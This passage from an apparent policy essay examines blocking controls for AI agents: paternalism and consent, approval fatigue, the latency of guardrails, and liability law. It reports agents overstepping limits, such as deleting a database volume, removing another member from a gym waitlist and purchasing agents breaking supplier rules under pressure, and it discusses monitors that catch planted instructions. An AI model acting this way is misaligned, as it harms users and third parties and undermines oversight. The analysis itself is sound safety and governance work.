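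Cuvin and colleagues found that warnings in the agent's instructions and separate guardrail models gave only partial and inconsistent protection. This is unsurprising, since the user asked for flowers and the agent is buying them. A firm spending limit would prevent some losses because it does not depend on how the page presents a charge. It would not stop a box from signing the user up for marketing or sharing their personal data.

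### Harm that nobody recognizes until later

An action can also be harmless by every available standard when the agent takes it. Suppose an agent saves a password in a project file, and the password grants more access than anyone realizes. The file may do no damage for months, until another agent finds it, as happened with the token at PocketOS. A rule against saving passwords would help, but only because engineers already know about this danger.

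Some harms cannot be detected from any single case. Suppose an agent that screens job applicants advances 30% of one group and 24% of another, although the two groups are equally qualified. Each rejection may look reasonable, so a control that reviewed them one at a time could approve them all. An auditor would need about 850 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. By then, about 50 people in the second group would have missed an interview they should have had.

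## User autonomy: approving, overriding and being refused

Even a control that assessed every danger correctly could block something its user had a right to choose, which would reduce the user's autonomy. Writers on AI agents use the word "autonomy" in two senses.

*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) describes a feminist account of autonomy in which people can exercise it by delegating tasks to others who carry out their decisions. For example, someone who finds travel websites impossible to use can still decide to visit a friend and have an agent book the train.

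*EEFA* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, uses "autonomy" in the other sense, to mean control over what the agent does. Its criteria include whether an agent stays within its task, asks for confirmation and lets the user intervene.

Blocking an agent's action can protect a user's control while reducing their freedom to delegate. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic designed auto mode to block this, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The block keeps the user in control of which branches are deleted, but a user who wanted the agent to decide now has to make the decision themselves.

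*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that people can keep the final choice over whether to use something an AI system made without controlling the action it carries out. A user who can't read an agent's script has little control over what the script does, even if they decide whether to run it.

### Whose interests a block serves

How far a user can fairly complain about a refusal depends on whom it protects.

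| Purpose of the block | Example | Should an informed order from the user lift it? |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce the user's own instructions | The user said to publish nothing before a review, and the agent tries to publish | Yes, because the instructions are the user's |
| Protect the user from a choice | The user orders the deletion of their only copy of a folder | Usually, after a warning |
| Protect a third party | The user tells the agent to cancel a stranger's booking | No |
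| Serve the provider | A shopping agent refuses to buy from its maker's competitor | Yes, unless the user knowingly accepted the limit |

In an example from Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next. The block upheld the user's choice of an internal audience.

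Blocks that serve the provider are harder to recognize, because a company that fears lawsuits can say a refusal protects the user when it mainly protects the company. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that people who oversee an agent's work not benefit when that work is approved, since they would then have a reason not to intervene. A provider that writes the rules for blocking has a similar conflict of interest. It gains from blocking too much if it would have to pay for the harm, and from blocking too little if interruptions drive customers away.

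### The argument against paternalism

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will do them good. A block that enforces the user's own rule doesn't fit this definition, because the user has consented to it.

The best-known argument against paternalism comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill took a person's voluntary choice as evidence that they found what they chose desirable, or at least endurable. Followers of Immanuel Kant object to paternalism even when it would benefit the person, because overruling a competent adult treats them as a means to their own good.

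Defenders of paternalism reply that it sometimes does more good than harm, or that restricting people now can preserve more of their freedom later. Suppose a control could predict that 95% of the users who order a certain deletion will regret it. A defender who counts only regrets would block the deletion, while a strict Kantian would let every user go ahead.

Soft paternalism, a position between these two, permits interference only to find out whether the person is acting voluntarily and knows the facts. Mill thought it right to seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because they do not want to fall into the river. If the danger was only possible, not certain, he thought others should warn a competent adult and then let them decide. An agent can nearly always wait for an answer, so Mill's example is a much better argument for pausing to warn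 the user than for refusing.

None of this applies when somebody else would suffer the harm. Mill held that people are not accountable to society for actions that concern only themselves, but are accountable for actions that damage the interests of others. His case for leaving people alone assumes that the person who chooses also bears the consequences. A user may know what their own files are worth to them better than any classifier can estimate it, but that doesn't entitle them to decide what losses other people should bear.

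Harm to third parties can still be a bad reason to block an action. Mill warned that governments can abuse prevention far more easily than punishment, because almost any legitimate freedom can be described as making some offense easier. An agent's email might offend someone, or its purchase might use up the last item in stock. A control that blocked every action that could conceivably harm someone would leave its user with little freedom.

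### Deleted files, a payment and a booking

Suppose a user tells an agent to delete a folder of their own photographs. If nobody else has an interest in the files and the user knows that no backup exists, the argument against paternalism implies that the agent should delete them. Auto mode roughly follows this rule, since it normally lifts a block on a destructive action once the user names that exact action. But naming the folder shows only that the user knows which files will be deleted. They may wrongly believe that a copy exists elsewhere, so a good warning would tell them whether anyone could restore the files.

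A payment to a suspected fraudster is a harder case. Guildhall Chambers (2023), a group of barristers, describes how fraudsters convinced Mrs Philipp that she urgently needed to move her money to "safe accounts". She instructed Barclays to send £700,000 to the United Arab Emirates in two payments, and later argued that the bank should not have done so. The UK Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* in July 2023, holding that a bank must promptly carry out its customer's own instruction, whether or not the payment is wise. A bank and its customer could agree otherwise in their contract.

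The court treated orders from a customer's representative differently. As Barrister Magazine's *Quincecare duty does not require banks to second-guess customers’ clear instructions* explains, a bank may still have to make inquiries if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the representative is defrauding the customer. When an AI agent orders a payment after reading a forged invoice, there is similar doubt about whether the customer wanted it. On this reasoning, checking a payment that the agent initiated restricts the user much less than refusing one that the user personally ordered.

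Singapore has gone further than the British court. Since July 2025, its police have been able to order banks to restrict the accounts of likely scam victims. The power is meant for people who insist they are not being scammed despite evidence that they are (Chua, 2025, *Police can control bank accounts of scam victims in S’pore*). One 75-year-old woman sent about S$600,000 over three to four years to a man posing as Elon Musk, and stopped only when the police issued an order (Mothership, 2026). The police had issued 12 orders by mid-February 2026 (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025*), so they seem to use the power sparingly.

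Some paternalism is easiest to justify in fraud cases because the victim's choice defeats the victim's own purpose, as when Mrs Philipp wanted her money to be safe. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) suggests that an AI system should warn its user about an untrustworthy recipient, then go ahead if the user shows genuine understanding. A warning might have been enough for Mrs Philipp, but probably not for the woman in Singapore. Mill himself made an exception for people too agitated to think properly, and fraudsters try to make their victims agitated by insisting on urgency. A payment agent could reasonably hold a suspicious transfer for a day and suggest that the user call someone they trust, but it would need much stronger evidence to refuse the transfer after that.

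Whether an agent wrongs a stranger by taking a place depends on how it got the place. Mill observed that whoever wins a competitive examination benefits from the losers' disappointment, and that the losers have no right to be spared it unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. An agent that books the last free place in a gym class therefore wrongs nobody. An agent that removes another member from the waitlist, as Andrew Bird's reportedly did, takes a place that someone already held. Bird could not have authorized this even with an explicit order, because the place was not his to give up. The case is less clear if the agent exploits a flaw to book months earlier than the gym allows. This removes nobody, but it gets around the rules that make the contest fair.

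### Approval fatigue

Asking users to approve an agent's actions seems to respect their freedom and their control, but it works only if they consider their answers. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. In 25% of interactive sessions, users avoid the prompts altogether by starting with permission checks turned off.

Most requests are harmless, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading them. OpenAI's Codex has an automatic reviewer for actions that would go beyond its restricted environment. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer approves about 99% of real requests, yet it refused 90% of synthetic examples of overreach. An attentive person might approve real requests just as often.

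Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. The table is based on Anthropic's totals.

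| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue therefore made human review worse, but it can't be the main reason testers let dangerous commands through, since they approved about 83% even near the start. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared what happened to a project that wasn't theirs.

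Anthropic had an interest in this result. It published the study while announcing that auto mode would become the default, and it promoted the feature for longer autonomous work in the same announcement. It did not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in the study. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than a developer working on a live system. The gap is so large that the classifier probably has some advantage over people who approve commands out of habit, but the study did not compare it with careful review. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

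Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the artificial setting, but users who chose different modes may have been doing different work.

Refusals were far more common in an independent experiment that described each action in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. In another group, a model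 passed only 10 actions to the participants, including all seven, and they blocked the seven 53.9% of the time.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because some of the unrequested actions in Yan's study were harmless and a user might welcome them. For example, 30 of 34 participants who reviewed every action approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. But the second group's result suggests that asking users about the right actions still lets many through.

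Asking for approval more often can give the user less control. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource and compares a control that asks a reviewer about five actions a day with one that asks about 500. The reviewer reads the five carefully, but by the three-hundredth harmless request is ready to approve a malicious one.

### Whether a habitual click is consent

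To consent to an action, a person has to know roughly what it is. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, users had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effects, so the user could not make an informed choice. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the action itself may not contain the information a user needs, because the harm can depend on earlier steps.

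A user who understands the risk and turns off approval prompts has consented to a general risk to themselves, much like someone who gives a house-sitter their keys. A user who clicks "approve" for the sixtieth time without reading has not made a decision about that action, so the click is weak evidence of what they wanted, though it may still be evidence of carelessness.

In Yan's experiment, some participants had said beforehand that the assistant should never take certain actions. When it later asked to take them, they approved 24 of 56 requests. They may have changed their minds once they saw the details, or they may have clicked without thinking. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They conclude that permission systems should not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences. A system that did so could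 give an agent permanent permission because a tired user kept clicking "approve".

Employers can test whether reviewers are still reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic did something similar with its testers. As users gain experience, they may supervise the work as a whole instead of each command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted agents more often.

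### Limits, overrides, reasons and appeals

Adjustable limits let users decide in advance how much an agent may do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic marketing article, describes a manager at the health technology company Garner Health who set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Writing the limits takes work, and users can make them far too loose. Among active users of Claude Code's command-line version, 5% have a rule that allows any shell command.

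The limits users set also vary in strength. If a user types "don't push until I review", auto mode blocks uploads of code, but Anthropic warns that this instruction can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation. A rule against uploads in the settings applies before the classifier sees the command, and nothing the user later types in the conversation can override it. This protects users who expect to be tired or hurried later, but they have to change the settings to make an exception.

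An override lets the user reverse one refusal. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, a Codex user can pick a denied action from a list and approve it for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action, and the automatic reviewer can still refuse if its policy does not let users override that kind of denial. This is much safer than turning off all checks to get one command through. However, it takes the user's time, and people can come to approve overrides out of habit, as they can with ordinary prompts.

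A system could also require a reason for each override. Mill proposed something similar for poisons, which have innocent uses. The seller would record the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose, so that honest buyers could still get the poison but murderers would find it harder to avoid detection. Recording the reason for an override would leave the choice with the user and help to establish later who had made it. Unlike a warning, the record would also be of some use to third parties who were harmed, though it would not restore what they had lost.

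Explaining a refusal helps users decide whether to rephrase a request, change a setting or give up. Claude Code names the rule behind a refusal, but sometimes it gives only a broad category, such as "Destructive or Unwanted Actions", and the user cannot look up the rule's wording in Anthropic's software. A fuller explanation would help honest users more, but it could also teach an attacker how to get past the control. Salerno and colleagues recommend that users be able to explain their own refusals too, by saying whether they are rejecting one action or the agent's whole approach. Otherwise, the agent may try the same bad idea with a different command.

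An appeal goes to someone other than the original decision-maker, so resending a blocked command to the same classifier with more context doesn't count as one. Independent review by a person would be a waste for most blocked commands, because the user can try a different command or run the blocked one themselves. It makes more sense for a frozen account or a large payment, where a refusal harms the user enough to justify the reviewer's time.

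Users who review whole plans make fewer decisions and have more context for each. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections are probably requests for improvement, so the gap doesn't measure how much better people are at spotting danger in a plan. A plan also can't include what the agent has yet to discover. PocketOS's agent decided to delete a volume only after its login details failed, so an early plan probably wouldn't have mentioned the deletion. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end, which suggests combining plan approval with a few later checks.

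### Refusal by a company and judgment by a court

A court normally hears both sides before it decides a case, gives reasons and allows an appeal. Barclays, for example, lost to Mrs Philipp in the Court of Appeal but then won in the Supreme Court. A company's software can refuse an action in seconds, under rules the company wrote, without hearing from the user. The software may give only vague reasons, and the user may have nobody outside the company to appeal to.

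Singapore's restriction orders give victims somewhat more recourse than this, though less than a court would. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Framework for restriction orders under Protection from Scams Act 2025*, an appeal goes to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final, and the order stays in force until then. Otherwise, the victim could send the money before the Commissioner decided.

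How much procedure a refusal needs depends partly on whether the user has alternatives. When Claude Code refuses to send a file, the user loses its help but can still send the file personally. A person whose banks are all under a restriction order has no such alternative. If a few companies' agents became the only practical way to shop or make payments, their refusals would have much the same effect as a legal ban, and users would have a stronger claim to be given reasons and to appeal to an outside body.

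Unblocked harm also takes away people's choices. The woman in Singapore can no longer decide how to spend her S$600,000, and a gym member who loses a place in a class can no longer attend it. Wang and colleagues observe that the people an agent harms often had no way to interact with it. Anyone who objects to blocking because it limits freedom should therefore count the victims' freedom too.

This reply justifies only blocks that prevent real harm. A false block takes a choice from the user without benefiting anyone else, and when harmful actions are rare, most blocks may be false. But a false block is often easier to recover from than the loss a correct block prevents. A wrongly refused user can usually add detail and try again, or do the job by hand, while the gym member could do neither.

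## What checking costs in time

A blocking control delays every action it checks, including the harmless ones it allows. The latency of a check is the time it adds before an action can take effect.

Suppose an agent books a train ticket in 20 steps and a control takes half a second to check each one. The checks add 10 seconds to the task, which the user notices if they are watching the screen but not if they have gone to lunch. An approval prompt, by contrast, causes more delay when the user is away. A user at the screen may answer in two seconds, but if the user is at lunch, the agent waits an hour.

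### Measured delays

The quickest checks use small classifiers. Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, timed one that scans what an agent's tools return, such as emails or customer records, for planted instructions. On one core of an Apple M-series processor, the median scan took about 39 milliseconds, and 95% took no more than about 72. They argue that users would not notice this delay, which is surely true of a single scan. But the agent can't read the text until the scan ends, so a task that involved reading 100 emails would take about four seconds longer.

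Checks take longer when a language model has to write out its reasoning. Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard, a model that checks each of an agent's actions before it runs. StepGuard writes a short analysis before its verdict, so each check takes about 600 milliseconds. On AgentDojo's simulated office and banking tasks, it ran 4.2 checks per task, adding 2.5 seconds, or 7% of the total time. Another model, ShieldAgent, took 900 milliseconds per check and ran 5.9 checks per task, adding 5.3 seconds. The extra checks probably came from refusals, since a blocked agent tries something else, which the model must also check.

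Some controls also repair the problems they find. Agents can save lessons from finished tasks and reuse them, and a bad lesson might teach an agent that routine cleanup means clearing the whole workspace. *ExpGuard* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates the risk of each lesson when the agent retrieves it and has a language model rewrite the risky ones. The system added an average of 9.7 seconds per task, with a standard deviation of 8.4 seconds. Because delays can't be negative, a spread that wide suggests that many were much shorter than the average and some were far longer, probably because the model was rewriting a lesson.

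Chen and colleagues also tested an auditing language model, which added 24 seconds per task, and a small classifier, which added 0.7 seconds. The auditor was the slowest control, but ExpGuard prevented more attacks in one test of lessons planted to do harm later. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time with no defense, 50% with the classifier, 33% with the auditor and 14% with ExpGuard.

The longest relative delays occur in robots. Wang and colleagues timed a simulated household robot on harmless tasks with and without a guardrail. With RoboSafe, a guardrail that uses a language model to reason about every action, tasks took 20 times as long when DeepSeek-V3.2 planned the robot's actions and 4.5 times as long when GPT-4o did. The relative delay therefore depends on the planner as well as the guardrail.

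These averages also include blocked tasks, which end early. RoboSafe blocked 75% of the harmless tasks in the DeepSeek test, so the tasks it allowed to finish may have slowed down by more than the average. Blocking can even make a guardrail appear to save time. With one version of EMBGuard, the average task took 4% less time than with no guardrail.

| Control | What it checks | Delay per check | Delay per task |
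|---|---|---|---|
| Dingeto and Leeney's classifier | Text returned by a tool | 39 ms (median) | – |
| StepGuard | Each proposed action | 600 ms | 2.5 s |
| Agent-Sentry's language model, if it checked everything | Each action with outside effects | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |
| ExpGuard | Saved lessons | – | 9.7 s |
| Auditing language model | Saved lessons | – | 24 s |
| RoboSafe, with GPT-4o planning | Each robot action | – | 23 s |

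The table does not reliably show which control is fastest, because the controls do different jobs and ran on different equipment. Dingeto and Leeney's classifier needed one ordinary processor core, while Agent-Sentry's language model ran on two high-end graphics processors. Zheng and colleagues name the processors used to train StepGuard but not those used to run it. Finding a planted instruction in an email is also easier than predicting what a saved lesson will lead an agent to do.

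The same delay can matter more on a shorter task. StepGuard's 2.5 seconds were a small part of tasks that lasted about 35 seconds. In one comparison by Sequeira and colleagues, a task took 4.3 seconds with Agent-Sentry running, so a similar delay would have lengthened it by more than half.

### Fast checks first

A system can avoid most of the delay by sending only doubtful actions to its slow check. If the fast check takes time *f*, the slow check takes time *s*, and the fast check passes on a share *e* of actions, then

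mean delay = *f* + *e* × *s*.

Agent-Sentry works this way, running a classifier and a fixed check before its language model. These two steps take less than 10 milliseconds per task. The language model would add 2.4 seconds to an average task if it reviewed every action, but it reviews only 3.1% of them, so it adds about 0.07 seconds on average (0.031 × 2.4).

In the main test by Sequeira and colleagues, the faster, layered system was nearly as accurate as the language model alone. The layered system blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of harmless tasks. The language model alone, with carefully tuned instructions, blocked 95.4% and allowed 98.0%.

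Almost no task is delayed by the average of 0.07 seconds. If an average task has two actions to check, and each has an independent 3.1% chance of going to the language model, about 94% of tasks are delayed by less than 10 milliseconds and the other 6% by at least 1.2 seconds. The share of actions sent to the language model also varies with the agent's work. It was 1% for a banking agent but 15% for a shopping agent, which often has to act on details from product pages that anyone could have written. At 15%, the average delay per task is about 0.36 seconds.

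The average is even less informative when a person does the slow check. If 3.1% of actions went to a reviewer who took five minutes, the mean delay would be about nine seconds per action, even though the reviewed actions would each wait five minutes and the rest would not wait for a reviewer at all. A company choosing a control should also ask how long the slowest 1% of tasks wait.

### Working while a check runs

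An agent can sometimes keep working during a check. Suppose it is buying flowers and has chosen the shop, the bouquet and the price. A control can start checking the order while the agent fills in the delivery address. If the check takes time *c* and the agent has other useful work lasting time *w*, the added delay is *c* − *w*, or nothing if the work takes longer than the check. A 2.4-second check that runs during three seconds of form-filling adds no delay. But if the agent then switches to a different bouquet, the control has to check the new order.

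Several checks can also run at once, so that the delay is the time the slowest one takes instead of the sum of them all. This isn't always worth the extra computation. If Agent-Sentry started its language model at the same time as its fast layers, it would save less than 10 milliseconds on a doubtful action but run the model about 32 times as often.

When a step is easy to reverse, such as moving a file to another folder on the user's own computer, the agent can act before the check finishes and undo the step if the check fails. This approach is poorly suited to sending the file to a customer, who may open it before the check ends.

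Selective holding goes further by letting preparatory steps proceed and holding only the final commitment. If the flower order takes 20 steps and each check takes 600 milliseconds, checking every step adds 12 seconds, while checking only the payment adds 0.6 seconds. But a preparatory step may also be a commitment. If the agent types a patient's name and diagnosis into a shop's search box, it has disclosed them even if it never pays. The system must therefore also hold any step that sends private information outside. The final check also needs a record of the earlier steps, since each may look harmless by itself.

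### Delay as protection

A cancellation window is a deliberate delay between accepting an action and carrying it out, during which someone can cancel it. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is one example. Unlike an ordinary check, which should be as short as possible, a cancellation window has to be long enough for a person to notice a mistake.

The best length for a window in which users can cancel a payment depends on how much waiting costs. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of an agent's payments is wrong, the average loss is $2,000, and users would catch half of the mistakes within an hour of being notified. A one-hour window then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × $2,000, or $1 per payment, so it is worthwhile if the wait costs less than $1 on average. The window would be worthwhile for an electricity bill that isn't due until next week, but not for a taxi waiting at the curb.

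The window also creates uncertainty for the other party to the transaction. A florist who starts on a bouquet while the buyer can still cancel may have to throw it away, but waiting for the window to close may make the delivery late. Companies can avoid this by sending the order to the seller only after the window closes, though the price may change or the last bouquet may sell in the meantime.

### Delay as a hazard

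In an emergency, delaying an action to check it can be more dangerous than letting it run. Suppose a security agent detects an intruder copying a company's files at 100 megabytes a second and proposes to disconnect the server. A 24-second audit would let the intruder copy another 2.4 gigabytes, and an approval prompt that nobody answered for 10 minutes would let them copy another 60 gigabytes.

To avoid delay in an emergency, a company can decide in advance which actions an agent may take without waiting for a person's approval. If an intruder gets into a server, letting the agent disconnect it is reasonable because staff can reconnect it, although customers lose the service in the meantime. A person can review the disconnection after the intruder has lost access. Wiping the server is not reasonable unless there is a good backup.

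Physical control allows even less time. A car moving at 50 kilometers an hour travels about half a meter in 39 milliseconds, 8 meters in 600 milliseconds and 17 meters in 1.2 seconds. Nobody proposes to steer a car with StepGuard, but a check that is barely noticeable in an office could be too slow for emergency braking. If a robot adjusts its movements 10 times a second, adding a 600-millisecond check to each adjustment would slow it to fewer than two a second.

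Simple rules are fast enough for this work but may catch less harm. In Wang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, AgentSpec, which matches each action against fixed rules, added almost no time and reduced the share of attacks that ended in harm from 48% to 36%. RoboSafe reduced it to 6%, but needed 23 seconds per harmless task and blocked 91% of those tasks. The study measured how long tasks took, but not whether the delays caused accidents.

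Checking earlier can save time. When Llama Guard, a safety classifier, screened a robot's instructions, the tasks it blocked ended after 2% to 6% of their usual time. When it screened the robot's plan instead, they ended after 30% to 88%, because the robot had to finish planning first. Guardrails that check individual actions often intervene after the robot has carried out part of the plan, when stopping may not be safe, for example if the robot is carrying a pan of hot oil. A robot could therefore use a slower model to check the instruction before it moves, and fast rules to limit its speed and force while it is moving.

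### Seconds compared with months

Legal processes are far slower than any of these checks. The US government's order against Claude Fable 5 took effect after nearly five hours, roughly 700 times as long as even the 24-second audit. Amazon waited about four months for its injunction against Perplexity, and a claim for damages can take years.

This comparison shows that a court cannot review an agent's actions one by one as they happen. But a check can take longer than the harm, as long as it finishes before the action starts. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, but a check on the delete command as long as the 24-second audit would still have come in time. A legal rule adopted a year earlier that required Railway to delay such deletions would also have come in time.

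The times also measure different things. A check's latency starts when an agent proposes an action, and the check decides only whether that action can go ahead. Amazon's four months started when it sued, and the injunction it won covered all later visits by Perplexity's agent until the appeals court suspended the order. Because a check must run again for each action, StepGuard's 2.5 seconds would add up to 29 days of waiting over a million tasks, mostly by the agents.

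Latency figures don't include the time it takes to correct a wrong decision. If a control wrongly refuses a payment and the provider takes three days to review the refusal, the user is delayed by three days, however quickly the control made the decision.

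## How liability and technical controls support or replace each other

A government that wants fewer accidents can make firms pay for the harm they cause, or it can set safety rules in advance. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, asked whether these policies are substitutes or complements. Economists had mostly treated them as substitutes and recommended whichever cost less to run. For example, the threat of a lawsuit is cheaper than a permit system when people cut down trees in their own yards, while rules are cheaper than countless lawsuits over air pollution. Governments often use both. American drug makers must test a drug before selling it and remain liable if it injures someone.

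A legal requirement to give an AI agent a blocking control is a safety rule of this kind, so the same question arises.

### Care under an uncertain standard

In a negligence case, the court announces how much care it requires only after the accident, so a firm has to guess beforehand. If the firm spends *x* on care, the expected harm is *A*(*x*), and the probability that the court will demand more than *x* is *R*(*x*). The firm minimizes *x* + *A*(*x*)*R*(*x*), while society's cost is *x* + *A*(*x*).

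Extra care saves the firm money in two ways, by preventing harm and by making a finding of negligence less likely. If the firm is almost certain what the court will require, a little extra spending takes it safely past the standard, so it tends to spend slightly too much. If it has very little idea, extra spending barely changes its chance of being held liable, so it may spend too little and hope for a lenient court.

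This example uses invented figures, in thousands of dollars. A firm thinks a court is equally likely to require it to spend 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 on safeguards for its agent. These amounts average 40, which is the best amount for society, so the firm's guess is right on average.

| Spending on safeguards | Expected harm | Cost to society | Cost to firm, no legal minimum | Cost to firm, legal minimum of 20 |
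|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 72 | Not allowed |
| 20 | 50 | 70 | **50** | 57.5 |
| 40 | 28 | **68** | 51.2 | **54** |
| 60 | 20 | 80 | 64 | 65 |
| 80 | 15 | 95 | 80 | 80 |

Without a legal minimum, the firm spends 20 on safeguards, which is too little. A minimum of 20 makes it spend 40, even though it was already spending that much. The minimum removes the possibility that a court will require no safeguards, so the chance that the court will require more than 20 rises from 60% to 75%. Spending 40 then becomes the cheapest choice.

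Kolstad and colleagues prove that, when a legal minimum level of care helps, the best minimum is generally below the ideal level, where the last dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of harm. If the law set the minimum at the ideal level, firms would still fear that a court would demand more, and they would spend too much on care. A minimum also makes matters worse if firms are already taking too much care.

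New technologies are the most likely to need both policies, because nobody yet knows what courts will expect of them. The paper's example was genetic engineering, and AI agents now seem to be in a similar position. However, the model assumes that the regulator enforces its minimum perfectly. It also leaves out firms that cannot pay and victims who do not sue, both of which are further reasons for a minimum in Shavell's model.

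### When omitting a control is negligent

Liability can also lead firms to install controls that no regulation requires. The American judge Learned Hand set out a well-known test of negligence in a 1947 case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Under his test, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the loss *L*. For a precaution that only reduces a risk, *P* is the reduction in probability.

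Suppose a firm's agent takes 200,000 actions a year on a customer database, and the firm could add a control that checks each one. The figures are again invented, except for the error rates, which are those Anthropic first reported for auto mode.

| Part of the burden | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Fixed fee | $3,000 |
| False blocks | 0.4% of actions, $5 of staff time each | $4,000 |
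| Delay | 0.6 seconds per action, with someone waiting a quarter of the time, at $60 an hour | $500 |
| **Total (*B*)** | | **$7,500** |

Without the control, the agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a permanent loss of $2 million. The control catches 83% of such actions, so it prevents an expected loss of 0.83 × 1% × $2 million, or $16,600. That is more than the $7,500 the control costs, so omitting it would be negligent.

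The answer depends heavily on false blocks. If the control wrongly blocked more than about 1.3% of actions, the burden would exceed the expected loss and the firm could reasonably do without it. A developer that reduces false blocks can therefore raise the legal standard for everyone who uses agents, without any change in the law. A good backup weakens the case for the control. If it cut the loss to $100,000, the control would prevent only $830 of expected harm, and a court should ask instead whether the firm had the backup.

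The calculation leaves out the user's loss of choice, which has no market price. It also shows why no single safeguard suits every agent. Blycha and colleagues conclude from a similar weighing that no responsible director could approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. Their conclusion is persuasive for an agent that can delete a customer database, but less so for one that only suggests recipes.

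### Safeguards and warnings as evidence

A claimant can best show that a precaution was affordable by pointing to someone who already used it. PocketOS could point to the 48-hour delay that Railway already had on its own dashboard. Railway's later decision to extend the delay would be less useful in court. American federal rules generally bar claimants from using a later repair to prove negligence, so that firms can fix a hazard without appearing to admit fault.

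*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine an AI system's safety architecture as evidence of how carefully people built and deployed it. Courts would also treat the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent and its predictions as a proxy for foresight, then map how each developer, deployer and user contributed to the harm. The system would have no legal personality. If a shopping agent had no spending limit, for example, the court would ask who decided to leave it out.

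Published experiments may count as warnings, as a firm's own logs and earlier incidents do. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing agent. They told the agents that state law required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000. Certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Under pressures such as a manager with a tight budget, all twelve models broke the rule in a substantial share of runs. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%.

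A firm that now relies on one sentence in an agent's instructions to keep its purchases legal will struggle to argue that a violation was unforeseeable.

### Compliance as a defense

If compliance were a complete defense, a firm that had followed every safety rule would not be liable for harm that still occurred. Kolstad and colleagues wrote in 1987 that no court accepted such a defense in negligence cases, but there are now close equivalents. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device bars most state-law claims that the device should have been safer.

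Such a defense would undo the benefit in the earlier example. With a legal minimum of 20 and no further liability, the firm would spend exactly 20. A minimum of 40 would work, but only if the regulator knew the ideal level of care and kept the minimum up to date. Lawmakers can therefore back a low minimum with liability or set a precise standard that protects firms that meet it, but combining a low minimum with a complete defense would be worse than either.

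Technical standards for AI agents can become outdated within months. For example, a rule written in early 2026 might have required a person to approve every dangerous command. In Anthropic's August study, people refused about 14% of such commands, while a classifier blocked 89%. If following the rule were a defense against liability, a firm that complied would have had no legal reason to add the classifier.

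The argument for a compliance defense is that it gives firms certainty. Without it, a firm could follow a detailed rule in good faith and still lose before a jury that already knows the harm occurred. Firms that fear this may block far too many harmless actions. A reasonable compromise is to presume that a compliant firm took proper care, unless the claimant shows that the firm knew of a danger the rule did not address.

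### Monitoring that helps the other side

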